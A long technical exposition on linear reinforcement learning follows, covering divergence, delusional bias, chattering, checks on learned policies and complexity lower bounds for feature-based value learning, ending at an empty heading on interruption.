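A target network is a copy of the weights that the learner uses to compute targets and refreshes only occasionally. Despite the name, it can also be used with linear learners. The targets stay fixed between refreshes, so learning becomes ordinary regression. In the one-weight example, the weight moves almost all the way to 1.8 times its old value before each refresh. It still diverges, growing about 357-fold after 1,000 updates, though far more slowly than without the target network.

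*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) proves that a learner that fully refits its weights before each refresh of the target network performs fitted value iteration, which alternates a backup with a projection. If this converges, it reaches the same projected fixed point as ordinary temporal-difference learning. In Kang's version of the two-state problem, state B leads back to itself, the discount is 0.99 and 99% of updates are in state A. Each refit then multiplies the weight by about 1.94, so the target network does not prevent divergence.

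Limiting the next-state value to the range of possible returns stops the growth. If the designer knows only that rewards lie between −1 and 1, that range is −10 to 10. In the one-weight example, a weight that starts positive then settles at 9, although the true values are 0. Mehta and Meyn note that earlier researchers used such limits to rule out divergence but claimed convergence only for tabular methods.

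Gradient temporal-difference methods add a correction for the effect of the weights on the target, which changes the direction of the update. One version keeps a second weight vector v, which learns to predict the error δ from the features:

v ← v + β [ δ − v·x ] x
w ← w + α [ δx − γ(v·x)x′ ]

In the one-weight example, v approaches 0.8w. The correction is then 0.9 × 0.8w × 2 = 1.44w, which turns an update of 0.8w into −0.64w. Learning is often slower, and v has to keep up with the changing weights. Wang (2026) points out in *Q-Learning with Stable Infinite-Dimensional Linear Function Approximation* that the convergence results for these methods concern evaluating a fixed policy and don't directly cover Q-learning, whose target contains a maximum over actions.

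Baird's remedy was to follow the full gradient of the squared Bellman error. If transitions are random, an unbiased update needs two independent samples of the next state, which ordinary experience does not provide. Mehta and Meyn tried this approach on their two-state problem and found that the squared Bellman error had two local minima.

Regularisation subtracts a multiple of the weights at every update. In the one-weight example, the multiple must exceed 0.8 to outweigh the outward push. If we restore the reward of 1 and the learner updates both states equally, the weight doesn't diverge even without a penalty. Adding a penalty of 0.9 then moves the fixed point from 0.71 to 0.31, which is further from the best-fitting weight of 2.95 and makes a poor solution worse.

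Averaging methods restrict the features and the way the learner fits them. Geoffrey Gordon proposed the idea in the 1990s, and Wang extended it in 2026 to learning from a single stream of experience under a fixed policy. The method converts weights to action values, backs up those values, and converts the results to new weights. If neither conversion can increase the largest difference between two sets of numbers, a full round multiplies that difference by at most the discount factor. The method then has exactly one fixed point, and Wang proves that the sampling error shrinks roughly as 1/√n, where n is the number of steps.

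The feature (1, 2) breaks this rule because it doubles any change in the weight at B. State aggregation satisfies the rule. If A and B are in one group, the reward is restored and both states are updated equally, both estimates settle at 5, close to the true values of 5.26 and 4.74. But averaging cannot use cosine features directly, because Wang's method requires features that are never negative. Averaging also cannot remove the error from treating different states alike.

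When fresh data are easy to collect, the simpler option is to avoid divergence by using Sarsa or complete returns, although exploration affects Sarsa's values and complete returns are noisier.

### What to log during a run

A diverging learner can look normal for many updates, especially with a small step size. The following measurements help to catch it early:

- The length of the weight vector, on a logarithmic scale. Sustained growth along a straight line means that the weights are growing exponentially.
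- The largest absolute estimate. If rewards lie between −R and R, no true value can exceed R/(1 − γ) in size. For cart-pole with a reward of 1 per step and a discount of 0.99, the limit is 100.
- The average of δ(w·x). Multiplying it by twice the step size gives approximately the change in the squared length of the weight vector per update. It is often positive early in learning, but it should fall to around zero or below.
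- The difference between the estimates and the actual returns. A steadily widening gap is a warning sign even if the estimates are still within the possible range.
- The share of updates in each region of the state space, compared with how often the greedy policy visits that region. A large mismatch does not prove that the learner will diverge, but it can explain why it did.

In the one-weight example, a weight that starts at 1 grows to only about 5 after 21 updates, but the estimate for B has by then passed 10. No true value can be that large when rewards lie between −1 and 1.

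Noise can also make the size of the weights fluctuate. *Non-Asymptotic Convergence of Stochastic Iterative Algorithms* (Chen and Maguluri, 2026) shows that a stable algorithm with a small enough constant step size has an expected squared error below the sum of a term that shrinks geometrically and a term proportional to the step size. If the fluctuations come from noise, repeating the run with half the step size should therefore reduce them.

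If the weights are growing, the same test helps identify the cause. In the one-weight example, halving the step size reduces the growth factor from 1.08 to 1.04, but the weight still diverges. If halving the step size stops the growth, the original step size was probably too large. For example, repeated updates in B alone pull the weight towards zero at small step sizes, but at step sizes above about 0.91, each update overshoots zero by more than the last.

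None of these measurements is certain to reveal a learner that has settled on the wrong solution. Running the learner from several starting weights and random seeds may reveal more than one outcome. Mehta and Meyn recommend estimating how well the policy from each run performs and keeping the best one.

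## Checking the policy that the weights produce

A learner can have stable weights and small value errors and still choose badly, because a small error can change which action has the highest estimate. In 1994, Singh and Yee proved a bound on the resulting loss for an agent that looks one step ahead and compares estimated state values. If no estimate is off by more than e, the agent loses at most 2γe/(1 − γ) compared with the optimal policy, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* explains. At a discount of γ = 0.99, that is 198e. Cart-pole values at this discount never exceed 100, so if the errors can be as large as 1, the bound is larger than any possible loss.

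### When smaller errors make the policy worse

*Reinforcement Learning From State and Temporal Differences* (Weaver and Baxter, 1999) presents a problem in which a closer fit to the values leads the agent to choose worse actions. The agent moves between states A and B. In either state, one action leads to A with probability 0.8 and the other leads to B with probability 0.8. The only reward is 1 for staying in B, so the agent should always aim for B. At a discount of 0.5, the true values under this policy are 0.64 for A and 1.44 for B.

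The learner has one feature, equal to 2 in A and 1 in B, so any negative weight ranks B above A. Under the optimal policy, the agent spends 80% of its time in B, and the weight with the smallest average squared error is

(0.2 × 2 × 0.64 + 0.8 × 1 × 1.44) / (0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 1) = 0.88

This weight gives estimates of 1.76 for A and 0.88 for B. A learner that starts at −10 and uses complete returns therefore starts with the right ranking but ends up reversing it. If the agent then aims for the state with the higher estimate, the true values fall to 0.04 for A and 0.24 for B. Adding the immediate reward to the comparison would correct its choice in B but not in A.

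Weaver and Baxter saw the same effect in backgammon, where their program passed a weighted sum of its inputs through a squashing function. In about half of the training runs, the win rate against a fixed opponent rose, dropped and then recovered. To study the drop, they had one version of the program play while a copy learned from its games. The copy's win rate fell from 46% to 30%. Its estimated value error rose at first, then halved while its play was still getting worse.

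They proposed learning the difference in value between the two possible next states. They proved that this never makes the policy worse in their two-state problem.

### Delusional bias

Bootstrapping can also cause failures. *Non-delusional Q-learning and Value Iteration* (Lu, Schuurmans and Boutilier, 2018) gives an example with four states, two features and no discounting. The agent starts in state 1 and can exit or advance in each state.

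| State | Action | Result | Features | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Exit | Reward 0.3, then state 4 with probability 0.1, otherwise the end | (0, 1) | w₂ |
| 1 | Advance | State 2 | (0.8, 0) | 0.8w₁ |
| 2 | Exit | End | (0, 0) | 0 |
| 2 | Advance | State 3 | (0.8, 0) | 0.8w₁ |
| 3 | Exit | End | (0, 0) | 0 |
| 3 | Advance | State 4 | (−1, 0) | −w₁ |
| 4 | Exit | End | (0, 1) | w₂ |
| 4 | Advance | Reward 2, then the end | (−1, 0) | −w₁ |

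Advancing everywhere would earn 2, but no weights produce that policy, because advancing in state 2 requires a positive w₁ and advancing in state 3 requires a negative w₁. The best policy the features allow exits in state 1 and advances in state 4. It earns 0.3 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.5 on average, and the weights (−2, 0.5) produce it.

Q-learning does not find this policy. If the agent takes both actions equally often while learning, the weights settle at about (−0.235, 0.279). In state 4, these weights give exiting a value of 0.279 and advancing a value of 0.235, although advancing would earn 2. The greedy agent exits in states 1 and 4 and earns 0.3.

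The cause is the update for advancing in state 2. Its target is the highest estimate in state 3, which is the 0.235 for advancing. The current estimate for advancing in state 2 is 0.8 × (−0.235) = −0.188, so the update raises w₁. But the target is right only if the agent advances in state 3, which requires w₁ to be negative. Raising w₁ also lowers the estimate for advancing in state 4.

Leaving out this one update corrects the policy. The weights then settle at about (−0.43, 0.29), so the agent advances in state 4 and earns 0.5.

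Lu and colleagues call the problem delusional bias. The learner backs up a value that depends on a combination of actions that no single weight vector would choose. More data does not help, because the conflict is in the targets. Lu and colleagues show that this bias can also cause divergence. In another example, a learner trained with a discount of 0 finds a better policy than one trained with a discount of 1, even when policies are scored by undiscounted return.

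### Tracking which choices are possible together

The remedy stores several values for each state and action, each with the set of weight vectors for which that value is correct. A backup keeps a value for every next action, rather than only the maximum, along with the weight vectors that would choose that action. It discards any combination that no weight vector can produce. At the end, the learner picks the set with the highest value in the starting state.

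In the four-state example, advancing from state 1 is worth 0 for every weight vector. If w₁ is positive, the agent advances in state 2 but exits in state 3, and if w₁ is negative, it exits in state 2. Exiting from state 1 is worth 0.5 if the weights make the agent advance in state 4, and 0.3 otherwise. The learner therefore picks weights that earn 0.5.

Lu and colleagues proved that this method finds the best policy the features allow, provided the values themselves are stored in a table. They tested it on small grids with four or five random features. Ordinary methods produced greedy policies with zero return in 19 of 20 trials, while the new method came close to the best possible return.

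The number of sets can make this method impractical. For a linear learner, checking whether a combination of choices is possible means solving a system of linear inequalities, which is manageable. With a fixed number of features, the number of sets grows only polynomially with the number of states, but the exponent in the bound rises with the number of features, so the bound is of no practical use for the cart-pole learner, which has 512 weights. Keeping the values in a table also gives up the generalisation that the features were meant to provide.

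*ConQUR* (Su, Ooi and colleagues, 2020) adapted the idea to deep Q-networks, which estimate action values with a neural network. It replaced the strict test with a penalty. For each next action used in a target, the penalty adds up how far other actions' estimates exceed that action's estimate. The method also trains several sets of weights in parallel, based on different choices of next actions, and drops the sets that score worst.

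They tested it on Atari games. The penalty alone, at one fixed strength, improved the standard deep Q-network in 11 of 19 games. For the full method, they took networks already trained on 200 million frames, froze all but the last layer, and retrained that layer on 4 million more. This made the method a linear learner on fixed features, so better features could not explain any improvement.

Across 59 games, the average score rose by 189%, but two games with 35-fold and 23-fold gains account for about half of that increase. A fairer comparison is with 16 copies of the network that had the same extra training without the penalty. ConQUR scored at least 10% higher in 16 games and 1–10% higher in 19, but more than 1% lower in 8. The gains suggest that delusional bias had affected the original networks, though the penalty may also have helped by making training steadier.

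### Exact evaluation can still lead to the worst policy

In *Understanding the Pathologies of Approximate Policy Evaluation when Combined with Greedification*, Young and Sutton (2020) showed that a learner that doesn't use bootstrapping can fail even when its features can represent the optimal policy and the exact value of every state that policy visits.

In these examples, the agent starts in state A and makes one choice. Going left takes it through B and then D, and going right takes it through C and then E. B and E are aliased, as are C and D. Going left always earns 0 in total and going right always earns 2, but the order of the rewards varies. The learner fits the values to complete returns under its current policy, switches to the greedy policy, and repeats.

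| Rewards on leaving B, D | Rewards on leaving C, E | Estimates for B, C after going left | Estimates for B, C after going right | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1, 1 | −1, 3 | 0, 1 | 3, 2 | Switches for ever |
| 1, −1 | 3, −1 | 0, −1 | −1, 2 | Keeps its first greedy policy |
| 1, −1 | −1, 3 | 0, −1 | 3, 2 | Always ends up going left |

The bottom row is the worst case. While the agent goes right, the learner correctly values C at 2 and E at 3. B shares E's weight, so its estimate is also 3, although its true value is 0. Left now looks better, so the agent switches. B's estimate then falls to 0, but C's falls to D's value of −1, so left still looks better.

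In Young and Sutton's diagnosis, the learner fits its values to the states the current policy visits, but improves the policy by comparing states that policy may rarely or never visit. The estimates for those states can be almost arbitrary because they depend on how the features generalise.

Updating more gradually does not solve the problem, because the average updates still point in the same directions. Young and Sutton ran Q-learning and two actor-critic methods, which use learned values to adjust a separate policy. In the worst-case problem, all three consistently ended up with the worse policy. Q-learning at first moved towards the better policy, then suddenly moved away from it.

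### Chattering

In the problem where the learner switches forever, the weights can look almost settled. Suppose the learner updates after each episode with a step size of 0.1, and its estimates are 1.6 for B and 1.5 for C. The agent goes left and earns 0. The returns are 0 from B and 1 from D, so the estimate for B falls to 1.44 and the estimate for C to 1.45. C's is now higher, so the agent goes right and earns 2. The returns are 2 from C and 3 from E, which raises B's estimate to 1.596 and C's to 1.505, and the agent goes left again. A smaller step size would keep the estimates closer together, but the policy would still switch.

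Researchers call this chattering. Geoffrey Gordon reported it in Sarsa in 1996 and later proved, in *Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation Converges to a Region*, that it does not turn into divergence. The proof covers one-step Sarsa with an epsilon-greedy policy that changes only between episodes. The learner evaluates one policy during each episode, so the average update pulls the weights towards that policy's fixed point. Because there are finitely many such policies, their fixed points are bounded, and the weights eventually enter a bounded region and stay there. Gordon acknowledges that the bound is too loose to show that the values are useful.

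*Demystifying Approximate Value-based RL with ε-greedy Exploration* (Gopalan and Thoppe, 2022) explains what happens inside the region. It divides the space of weights into zones, one for each greedy policy. Where two zones meet, the average updates on both sides may point towards the boundary. The weights then slide along it until the two updates cancel out, while the policy keeps switching.

The main example has two states, two actions and features that can represent the optimal action values exactly. Of three runs from the same starting weights, one reached the optimal policy, one reached a worse policy, and one switched endlessly between two suboptimal policies. In another problem, Q-learning reliably converged to the worst of the four deterministic policies.

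*Feature-Based Aggregation and Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) uses "chattering" more narrowly, only for cases where the weights converge but the policy keeps switching. If the step size shrank to zero in the left-or-right example, both estimates would approach 1.5 and the agent would go right about half the time, earning 1 on average instead of 2. The survey also warns that there is no guarantee that any policy in such a cycle is good.

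Shrinking step sizes may sometimes stop the switching. In small experiments from *Convergent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Stochastic Shortest Path Problem* (2025), chattering in linear Sarsa disappeared after a while, and an actor-critic method never chattered. Smoother policies, such as softmax, can also help. On Young and Sutton's switching problem, the actor-critic methods settled on a random mixture of left and right, which is stable but worse than always going right.

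### Measured return against predicted value

The most direct check is to freeze the weights, turn off exploration and measure the average return over many new episodes. The designer can then compare this average with the predicted value of the starting state. Sarsa's predictions include the effect of exploration, so for that comparison the returns should be measured with the agent exploring as it did in training.

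A large gap between the predicted and measured return means that the values are wrong, but a policy can be bad even when the two match closely. In the four-state example, Q-learning predicts 0.279 and the greedy agent earns 0.3. In Young and Sutton's worst case, the prediction and the return are both exactly 0.

To detect these failures, the designer has to test actions that the policy avoids. From each state in a sample, the agent takes a different action once and then follows its policy. In state 4 of Lu and colleagues' example, advancing earns 2 and exiting earns 0, although the estimated values are 0.235 for advancing and 0.279 for exiting. In Young and Sutton's worst case, going right once earns 2 instead of 0. The test is easiest with a simulator that can start from any chosen state.

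The designer can detect chattering by saving the weights at regular intervals and counting how many greedy actions change between saves on a fixed sample of states. Averaging the saved weights may not help. In the left-or-right example, the average gives B and C the same estimate, so the agent's choice depends on how it breaks ties. Keeping the saved weights whose policy has the highest measured return would select the better policy.

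### Repeated seeds

A single run can also mislead because the same learner may reach different policies by chance. In Mehta and Meyn's two-state problem, about half the runs reached a good policy and the rest reached a bad one, so an average over all runs would describe neither. Reporting the result of every run is better.

The number of runs needed depends on how rare the bad outcome is. If it occurs in half of all runs, five runs will miss it 3% of the time. If it occurs in a tenth of them, five runs will miss it 59% of the time, and 22 runs will miss it about 10% of the time. A designer who keeps the best policy should measure its return again on new episodes, because the best of many noisy averages is partly due to luck.

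Even when every seed leads to the same policy, that policy may be bad, as in Gopalan and Thoppe's second problem.

### Direct search over the weights

The designer can also ignore the value estimates and search for weights whose greedy policy earns a high measured return. In the four-state example, multiplying both weights by the same positive number leaves the policy unchanged, so only their direction matters. About 23% of directions give the policy worth 0.5, so ten random directions have about a 93% chance of including at least one that does. Q-learning, with both actions equally likely during training, settles on the policy worth 0.3.

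Random search becomes impractical with hundreds of weights. One alternative is to start from the learned weights, make small random changes and keep those that improve the return. Another is to use a policy-gradient method, which makes the action probabilities vary smoothly with the weights and follows the gradient of the expected return. The probabilities must be smooth because the return of a greedy policy is generally not a differentiable function of the weights, as Baxter and Bartlett point out in *Reinforcement Learning in POMDP's via Direct Gradient Ascent* (2000).

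Young and Sutton note that a policy-gradient method based on complete returns avoids the failures in their examples. The best policy the features allow is always a fixed point of this method, and the method cannot cycle if its step sizes shrink suitably. However, it can stop at a local optimum, and its updates are noisier than those of value-based methods. Agarwal, Henaff and colleagues (2020) agree in *PC-PG* that optimising the policy directly avoids delusional bias, but warn that such methods often explore too little.

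If direct search finds a better policy with the same features, the features were good enough and the learning method was at fault. If it does not, the features may be unable to represent a better policy, or the search may have missed one.

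## Judging how much data and computation learning will need

A linear learner's features may be able to represent the right action values even when no learning method can find the weights in a reasonable number of episodes. Ordinary regression does not have this problem because, with d features, the exact values of d examples with linearly independent feature vectors determine every weight. A reinforcement learner has to find the rewards before it can learn from them. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, note that a learner often needs more than features that express the target function perfectly.

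Most of the results below concern episodes of H steps without discounting, and many allow separate weights for each step. With a discount γ, 1/(1 − γ) plays the role of H, so a discount of 0.99 corresponds to about 100 steps. The data or computation needed is polynomial if it grows no faster than a fixed power of quantities such as d and H. If it grows exponentially, it soon becomes too large to be practical.

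### A reward hidden in a tree

*Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Du, Kakade and colleagues, 2019) builds a hard problem from a tree. The agent starts at the root and goes left or right at each level. One leaf gives a reward of 1, and everything else gives 0. A tree with 100 levels has 2⁹⁹ leaves, or about 6 × 10²⁹. Without information about which leaf has the reward, the agent can only try them one at a time.

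Features that approximate the right values need not provide a clue. Suppose a small tree has four leaves with these three features:

(1, 1, 1)/√3, (1, −1, −1)/√3, (−1, 1, −1)/√3, (−1, −1, 1)/√3

Each vector has length 1, and any two of them have a dot product of −1/3. If the reward is at the second leaf, using that leaf's feature vector as the weight vector gives an estimate of 1 there and −1/3 at the others, so the largest error is 1/3. The same method works wherever the reward is, so the features can't be used to locate it, and finding no reward at the first leaf rules out only that leaf.

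The number of nearly orthogonal directions grows exponentially with the number of features. The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma guarantees k vectors of length 1 whose dot products all lie between −e and e if there are at least 8 ln(k)/e² features. Random directions almost always meet this condition, so the features need no special design. For 2⁹⁹ leaves and e = 0.1, about 55,000 features are enough. Some weight vector then puts every leaf's value within 0.1 of the truth, but the agent still has to search about 6 × 10²⁹ leaves.

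Du and colleagues turned this into a theorem. It covers problems with two actions, deterministic transitions and rewards, and a total reward between 0 and 1. The features can express every policy's action values to within an error of δ, and the algorithm knows all the transitions in advance. To return a policy within 1/2 of optimal with probability 0.9, any algorithm still needs a number of episodes of at least the order of

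min( number of states, 2^H, exp(dδ²/16) )

The agent in this problem knows how to reach every leaf but not which one is worth reaching.

The last term is large only if the features' error is roughly √(H/d) or more. For the cart-pole learner, with 512 weights and 100 steps, this threshold is about 0.44, nearly half the range of possible returns. At an error of 0.1 the last term is only 1.4, so the theorem rules out nothing, though this does not prove that cart-pole is easy.

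Searching directly for a good policy has the same problem. Suppose the only feature is 1 for left and −1 for right, with a separate weight for each level. The sign of each weight decides one turn, so some set of weights leads to the reward, but the learner has to find the rewarded leaf to find those weights. Du and colleagues also proved an exponential lower bound for features that rank the actions perfectly and by a clear margin. By contrast, a learner that can watch an expert follow the optimal policy needs only a polynomial number of demonstrations.

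### When the optimal values are exactly linear

These lower bounds for value-based learning rely on approximation error. Zheng Wen and Benjamin Van Roy showed in 2013 that an agent can limit its suboptimal choices to at most d episodes if the features express the optimal action values exactly and both transitions and rewards are deterministic.

Random rewards can make the same assumption useless. Weisz, Amortila and Szepesvári (2020), in *Exponential Lower Bounds for Planning in MDPs With Linearly-Realizable Optimal Action-Value Functions*, proved a lower bound under these conditions:

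- One weight vector gives the optimal action values exactly in every state.
- Transitions are deterministic, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and only the rewards at the last step are random.
- The learner has a simulator that it can start from any state and action.
- The number of actions grows exponentially with the number of features.

Any method that reliably finds a near-optimal action then needs a number of simulator calls that is exponential in the smaller of d and H.

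In this construction, each action has its own direction, nearly orthogonal to the others, and the same hidden action is best throughout the tree. Its advantage is large at the first step and shrinks by a constant factor at each later step. If it halved each time, an advantage of 0.25 at the first of 20 steps would be about 0.0000005 at the last. The learner must either try a vast number of actions or detect a tiny difference between random rewards.

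Planning can need fewer simulator calls when there are few actions. Weisz, Amortila and colleagues (2021), in *On Query-efficient Planning in MDPs under Linear Realizability*, assume that each state's value under the optimal policy is linear in the features. Their algorithm, TensorPlan, needs a polynomial number of simulator calls when the number of actions is fixed. The exponent grows with the number of actions, so the method suits problems with two or three actions but not hundreds.

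### A constant gap between actions

The 2020 construction relies on tiny differences between actions at the last step. A natural remedy is to assume that the best action beats the second-best by at least a fixed amount in every state. This works with a simulator because the learner can start at the last step, identify the best actions from a moderate number of samples, and work backwards.

Without a simulator, learning may take exponentially many samples even with a constant suboptimality gap. *An Exponential Lower Bound for Linearly-Realizable MDPs with Constant Suboptimality Gap* (Wang, Wang and Kakade, 2021) assumes such a gap, exactly linear optimal action values and exponentially many actions. The agent learns from ordinary episodes with a random starting state. To have more than a 10% chance of finding a policy within 0.05 of optimal, any algorithm needs at least 2^(c·min(d,H)) samples,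 where d is the feature dimension, H is the horizon and c is a positive constant.

In this problem, every action has at least a 50% chance of sending the agent to a terminal state. The agent can learn which action is best only by choosing it or by surviving to the last step. With 20 steps, the chance of surviving is at most 1 in 2¹⁹, or about 1 in 524,000.

This construction uses about exp(d/288) actions for d features, which is only 5 for 512 features but about 35 million for 5,000. The result therefore doesn't apply to a cart-pole learner with two actions. Like the other lower bounds, it shows only that some problems with these properties are hard.

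### Optimistic least-squares value iteration

Linear MDPs, in which rewards and transition probabilities are both linear in the features, avoid these exponential costs. Jin and colleagues gave the first algorithm for them that needs no simulator and has polynomial costs in both data and computing time. Before each episode, it works backwards from the last step of the episode to the first. For each step:

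1. It takes the feature vectors x of the actions the agent chose at that step in earlier episodes, and computes Λ = λI + sum of xxᵀ, where I is the identity matrix.
2. It fits the weights to one-step targets by regularised least squares: w = Λ⁻¹ × sum of x [ r + max over a′ of Q(s′,a′) ].
3. It adds a bonus for uncertainty and caps the result at H, the largest possible return:

Q(s,a) = min{ w·x(s,a) + β √( x(s,a)ᵀ Λ⁻¹ x(s,a) ), H }

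The agent then follows the greedy policy for one episode and adds the new transitions to its data.

The bonus is larger in directions where the agent has less data. Suppose λ = 1 and the agent has tried an action with features (1, 0) eight times but never one with features (0, 1). Then Λ has 9 and 1 on its diagonal, so the bonus is β/3 for the first action and β for the second. An action with features (0.6, 0.8) gets a bonus of about 0.82β because it points mostly in the direction the agent hasn't tried.

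If β is large enough, the estimates are very unlikely to fall below the optimal values. Each action the agent chooses is then either good or overestimated, and if it is overestimated, the new data help correct the estimate. Q-learning with little random exploration lacks this mechanism, which is why it could settle on the bad policy in Mehta and Meyn's two-state problem.

Regret is the total reward the agent is expected to lose, over all episodes, by not following the optimal policy from the start. With rewards between 0 and 1 and feature vectors no longer than 1, Jin and colleagues proved that with high probability the regret is at most of the order of

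√(d³H³T)

where T is the total number of steps, ignoring logarithmic factors. The number of states does not appear in the bound, and neither does the number of actions. Dividing by the number of episodes, T/H, shows that the average loss per episode falls below ε after roughly d³H⁴/ε² episodes. With 10 features, 10 steps and ε = 1, that is already 10 million episodes. The formula is a worst-case guarantee and a poor forecast of how long a particular learner will take.

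In *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, Hu and colleagues (2022) improved the regression and the bonus, and reached the best possible worst-case regret up to logarithmic factors. A gap between actions also helps in a linear MDP without a simulator. *Logarithmic Regret for Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2020) proves that, with a fixed gap, the regret of Jin and colleagues' algorithm grows only logarithmically with T.

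The algorithm also tolerates a small departure from linearity, provided the error is small for the whole distribution over next states. If every event's probability and every expected reward is accurate to within ζ, the extra loss per step is at most of the order of ζdH. It is not enough for the error in each next state's probability to be small, because these errors can add up. Suppose an action leads to one of a million states with equal probability. Predicting a probability of 0 for each state is off by only a millionth per state, but the errors add up to 1. Du and colleagues' lower bound also covers models with errors of this kind.

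### Bellman completeness

Many algorithms repeatedly fit their weights to one-step backups of their own estimates. If the features are Bellman complete, the exact backup of any linear estimate is also linear in the features, so the only errors in each fit come from limited data. Otherwise, each fit may also add an approximation error that later fits amplify.

Adding a feature can destroy Bellman completeness. Suppose three states form a cycle, A to B to C and back to A, with a reward of 1 at each step and a discount factor of 0.9. Every state has a true value of 10. With one constant feature, a Bellman backup turns an estimate of c into 1 + 0.9c, which is also constant, so the feature is Bellman complete. Repeated fitting converges to 10, whatever mixture of states the data contain.

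Now add a second feature that is 1 in A, 3 in B and 0 in C. The true values are still in the span, with a weight of 0 on the new feature. But if the constant has weight c and the new feature has weight w, the backed-up values are

A: 1 + 0.9(c + 3w)
B: 1 + 0.9c
C: 1 + 0.9(c + w)

The backup would stay in the span only if the difference between B and C were three times the difference between A and C, but the differences are −0.9w and 1.8w. If the data come only from A and C, each fit sets the new weight to 1.8w, so any nonzero starting weight grows without limit. With the extra feature, a method that converged on any data can now diverge.

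Adding features to a linear MDP doesn't cause this problem. Its reward and transition formulas can give a new feature a weight of 0, so it remains a linear MDP and therefore Bellman complete. For the same reason, the assumption that every policy's action values are linear still holds when features are added. Ke, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Frozen Policy Iteration*, consider this an important advantage over Bellman completeness, because designers rarely know in advance which features to leave out. Extra features can still increase the amount of data needed.

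### When every policy's values are linear

With a simulator, learning is efficient if the features express every policy's action values exactly. If the features express them only to within δ, Weisz and colleagues report that polynomial methods can still find a policy within the order of √d × δ of optimal, where d is the number of weights. For 512 weights, √d is about 23. Reducing the loss to the order of δ requires exponential amounts of data and computation.

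The amount of recorded data needed for learning depends on how the data were collected. Tkachuk, Szepesvári and Tan (2026), in *Trajectory Data Suffices for Statistically Efficient Policy Evaluation in Fixed-Horizon Offline RL*, assume that the data cover every state and action that any policy could reach. Even then, the amount needed may grow with the number of states if the records are isolated transitions, whereas a polynomial number of complete episodes from one policy is enough to find a near-optimal policy. Using their method to estimate the value of a different policy also requires knowing the policy that generated the data. A designer who logs experience should therefore keep whole episodes and the probability of each action.

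### Few samples can still mean too much computing

A method may need few episodes but an impractical amount of computing time to choose actions. Some algorithms maintain the set of all weight vectors consistent with the data and follow the one with the highest predicted return. They need only a polynomial number of episodes under Bellman completeness, but searching this set is a hard optimisation problem.

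Adding an exploration bonus would take less computation, but *End-to-End Efficient RL for Linear Bellman Complete MDPs with Deterministic Transitions* (Mhammedi, Rakhlin and Okolo, 2026) explains why this fails. The usual bonuses are not linear in the features, and Bellman completeness does not guarantee that the backup of a function outside the features' span will be in the span. In a linear MDP, the backup of any function is in the span.

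*Exponential Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Kane, Lovett and colleagues, 2023) shows that no algorithm can solve one class of problems in polynomial time, if a widely used conjecture holds. The problems have three actions, deterministic transitions, random rewards, and optimal state and action values that are exactly linear. Algorithms such as TensorPlan can solve them with a polynomial number of samples, but under the conjecture, finding a policy within 1/8 of optimal takes time exponential in roughly the fourth root of d or H, whichever is smaller.

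The proof encodes 3-SAT, a logic problem, in the decision problem. Solving 3-SAT means determining whether some assignment of true or false to the variables satisfies every clause of a formula. Each state contains one assignment, and actions change the values of variables. The agent does best by reaching a satisfying assignment quickly, but rewards at the end of the episode are so rare that they hardly help the search. A fast learning algorithm could therefore solve 3-SAT quickly, which is conjectured to be impossible. If the rewards were deterministic, learning would take time proportional to only dH.

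Two algorithms from 2026 show that stronger assumptions about the features can close the gap between sample efficiency and computational efficiency. Both require deterministic transitions but allow random rewards and starting states.

Ke and colleagues assume that every policy's action values are linear. Their agent calls an action covered when the square-root term in the bonus formula is below a threshold. In each state, it takes an uncovered action if there is one and the greedy action otherwise. After the episode, the algorithm records only the last uncovered action taken and the total reward that followed. It also freezes the policy in every state where all the actions are covered. Because transitions are deterministic, taking the recorded action again would lead to the same states and the same frozen choices. The recorded return therefore remains a valid sample for all later policies.

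A simplified version, tested on cart-pole with tile-coded features and five random seeds, learned better with freezing than without. The theory gives little assurance at that scale. If the features can represent the values only to within κ, the guarantee allows an extra loss per episode on the order of √d × H²κ, where d is the number of weights and H is the number of steps. For 512 weights, 100 steps and κ = 0.001, that is about 226, more than the maximum return of 100.

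Mhammedi and colleagues assume Bellman completeness instead. Their algorithm first looks for policies that reach feature directions not yet covered, and it can find at most d such directions for each step of the episode. It then estimates the immediate rewards using data from policies that cover these directions, and plans with those estimates. With deterministic transitions, the backups in the planning stage contain no noise, so the fits can be exact. The algorithm runs in polynomial time even with very many actions, provided it can find the highest-scoring action in a given state.

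Ke and colleagues leave random transitions as an open problem for their method. The standard cart-pole simulation meets the condition of deterministic transitions, but it would not if a person randomly overrode the agent's actions.

### What a designer can check

The strongest guarantees rest on assumptions that are hard to confirm. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2025) describes Bellman completeness as "rarely checkable in practice" and suggests a partial test. The designer collects data with a random policy, fits value functions by regularised least squares, and measures the Bellman errors on data left out of the fit. If the errors grow with the length of the episode, the features are probably inadequate. Small errors are less informative, because a random policy may never reach the states that matter.

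In a small problem with known rules, the designer can also apply the Bellman backup to a few randomly chosen weight vectors and run the rank test on each result. A single failure disproves Bellman completeness, but it can't be proved this way, however many results pass. In the table, "efficient" means polynomial in both data and computing time.

| Assumption about the features | What it guarantees | Can a designer check it? |
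|---|---|---|
| They rank the actions correctly | No efficient learning in general, even with known transitions | Only after finding the best actions |
| They express the optimal action values approximately | No efficient learning in general if the error is about √(H/d) or more | Only after finding the optimal values |
| They express the optimal action values exactly | Efficient learning if transitions and rewards are deterministic; otherwise the cost may be exponential | Only after finding the optimal values |
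| The same, with a constant gap between actions | Efficient learning with a simulator; without one, the cost may be exponential | Only after finding the optimal values |
| They express every policy's action values exactly | A polynomial number of episodes; efficient learning with a simulator or deterministic transitions | Testing a few policies can disprove it but not prove it |
| They are Bellman complete | A polynomial number of episodes; efficient learning with deterministic transitions | Testing a few backups can disprove it but not prove it; each new feature requires a new check |
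| They make the problem a linear MDP | Efficient learning from ordinary episodes | Always true for a table; false for a deterministic problem with more possible next states than features |

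## Predicting how a learner will respond to interruption

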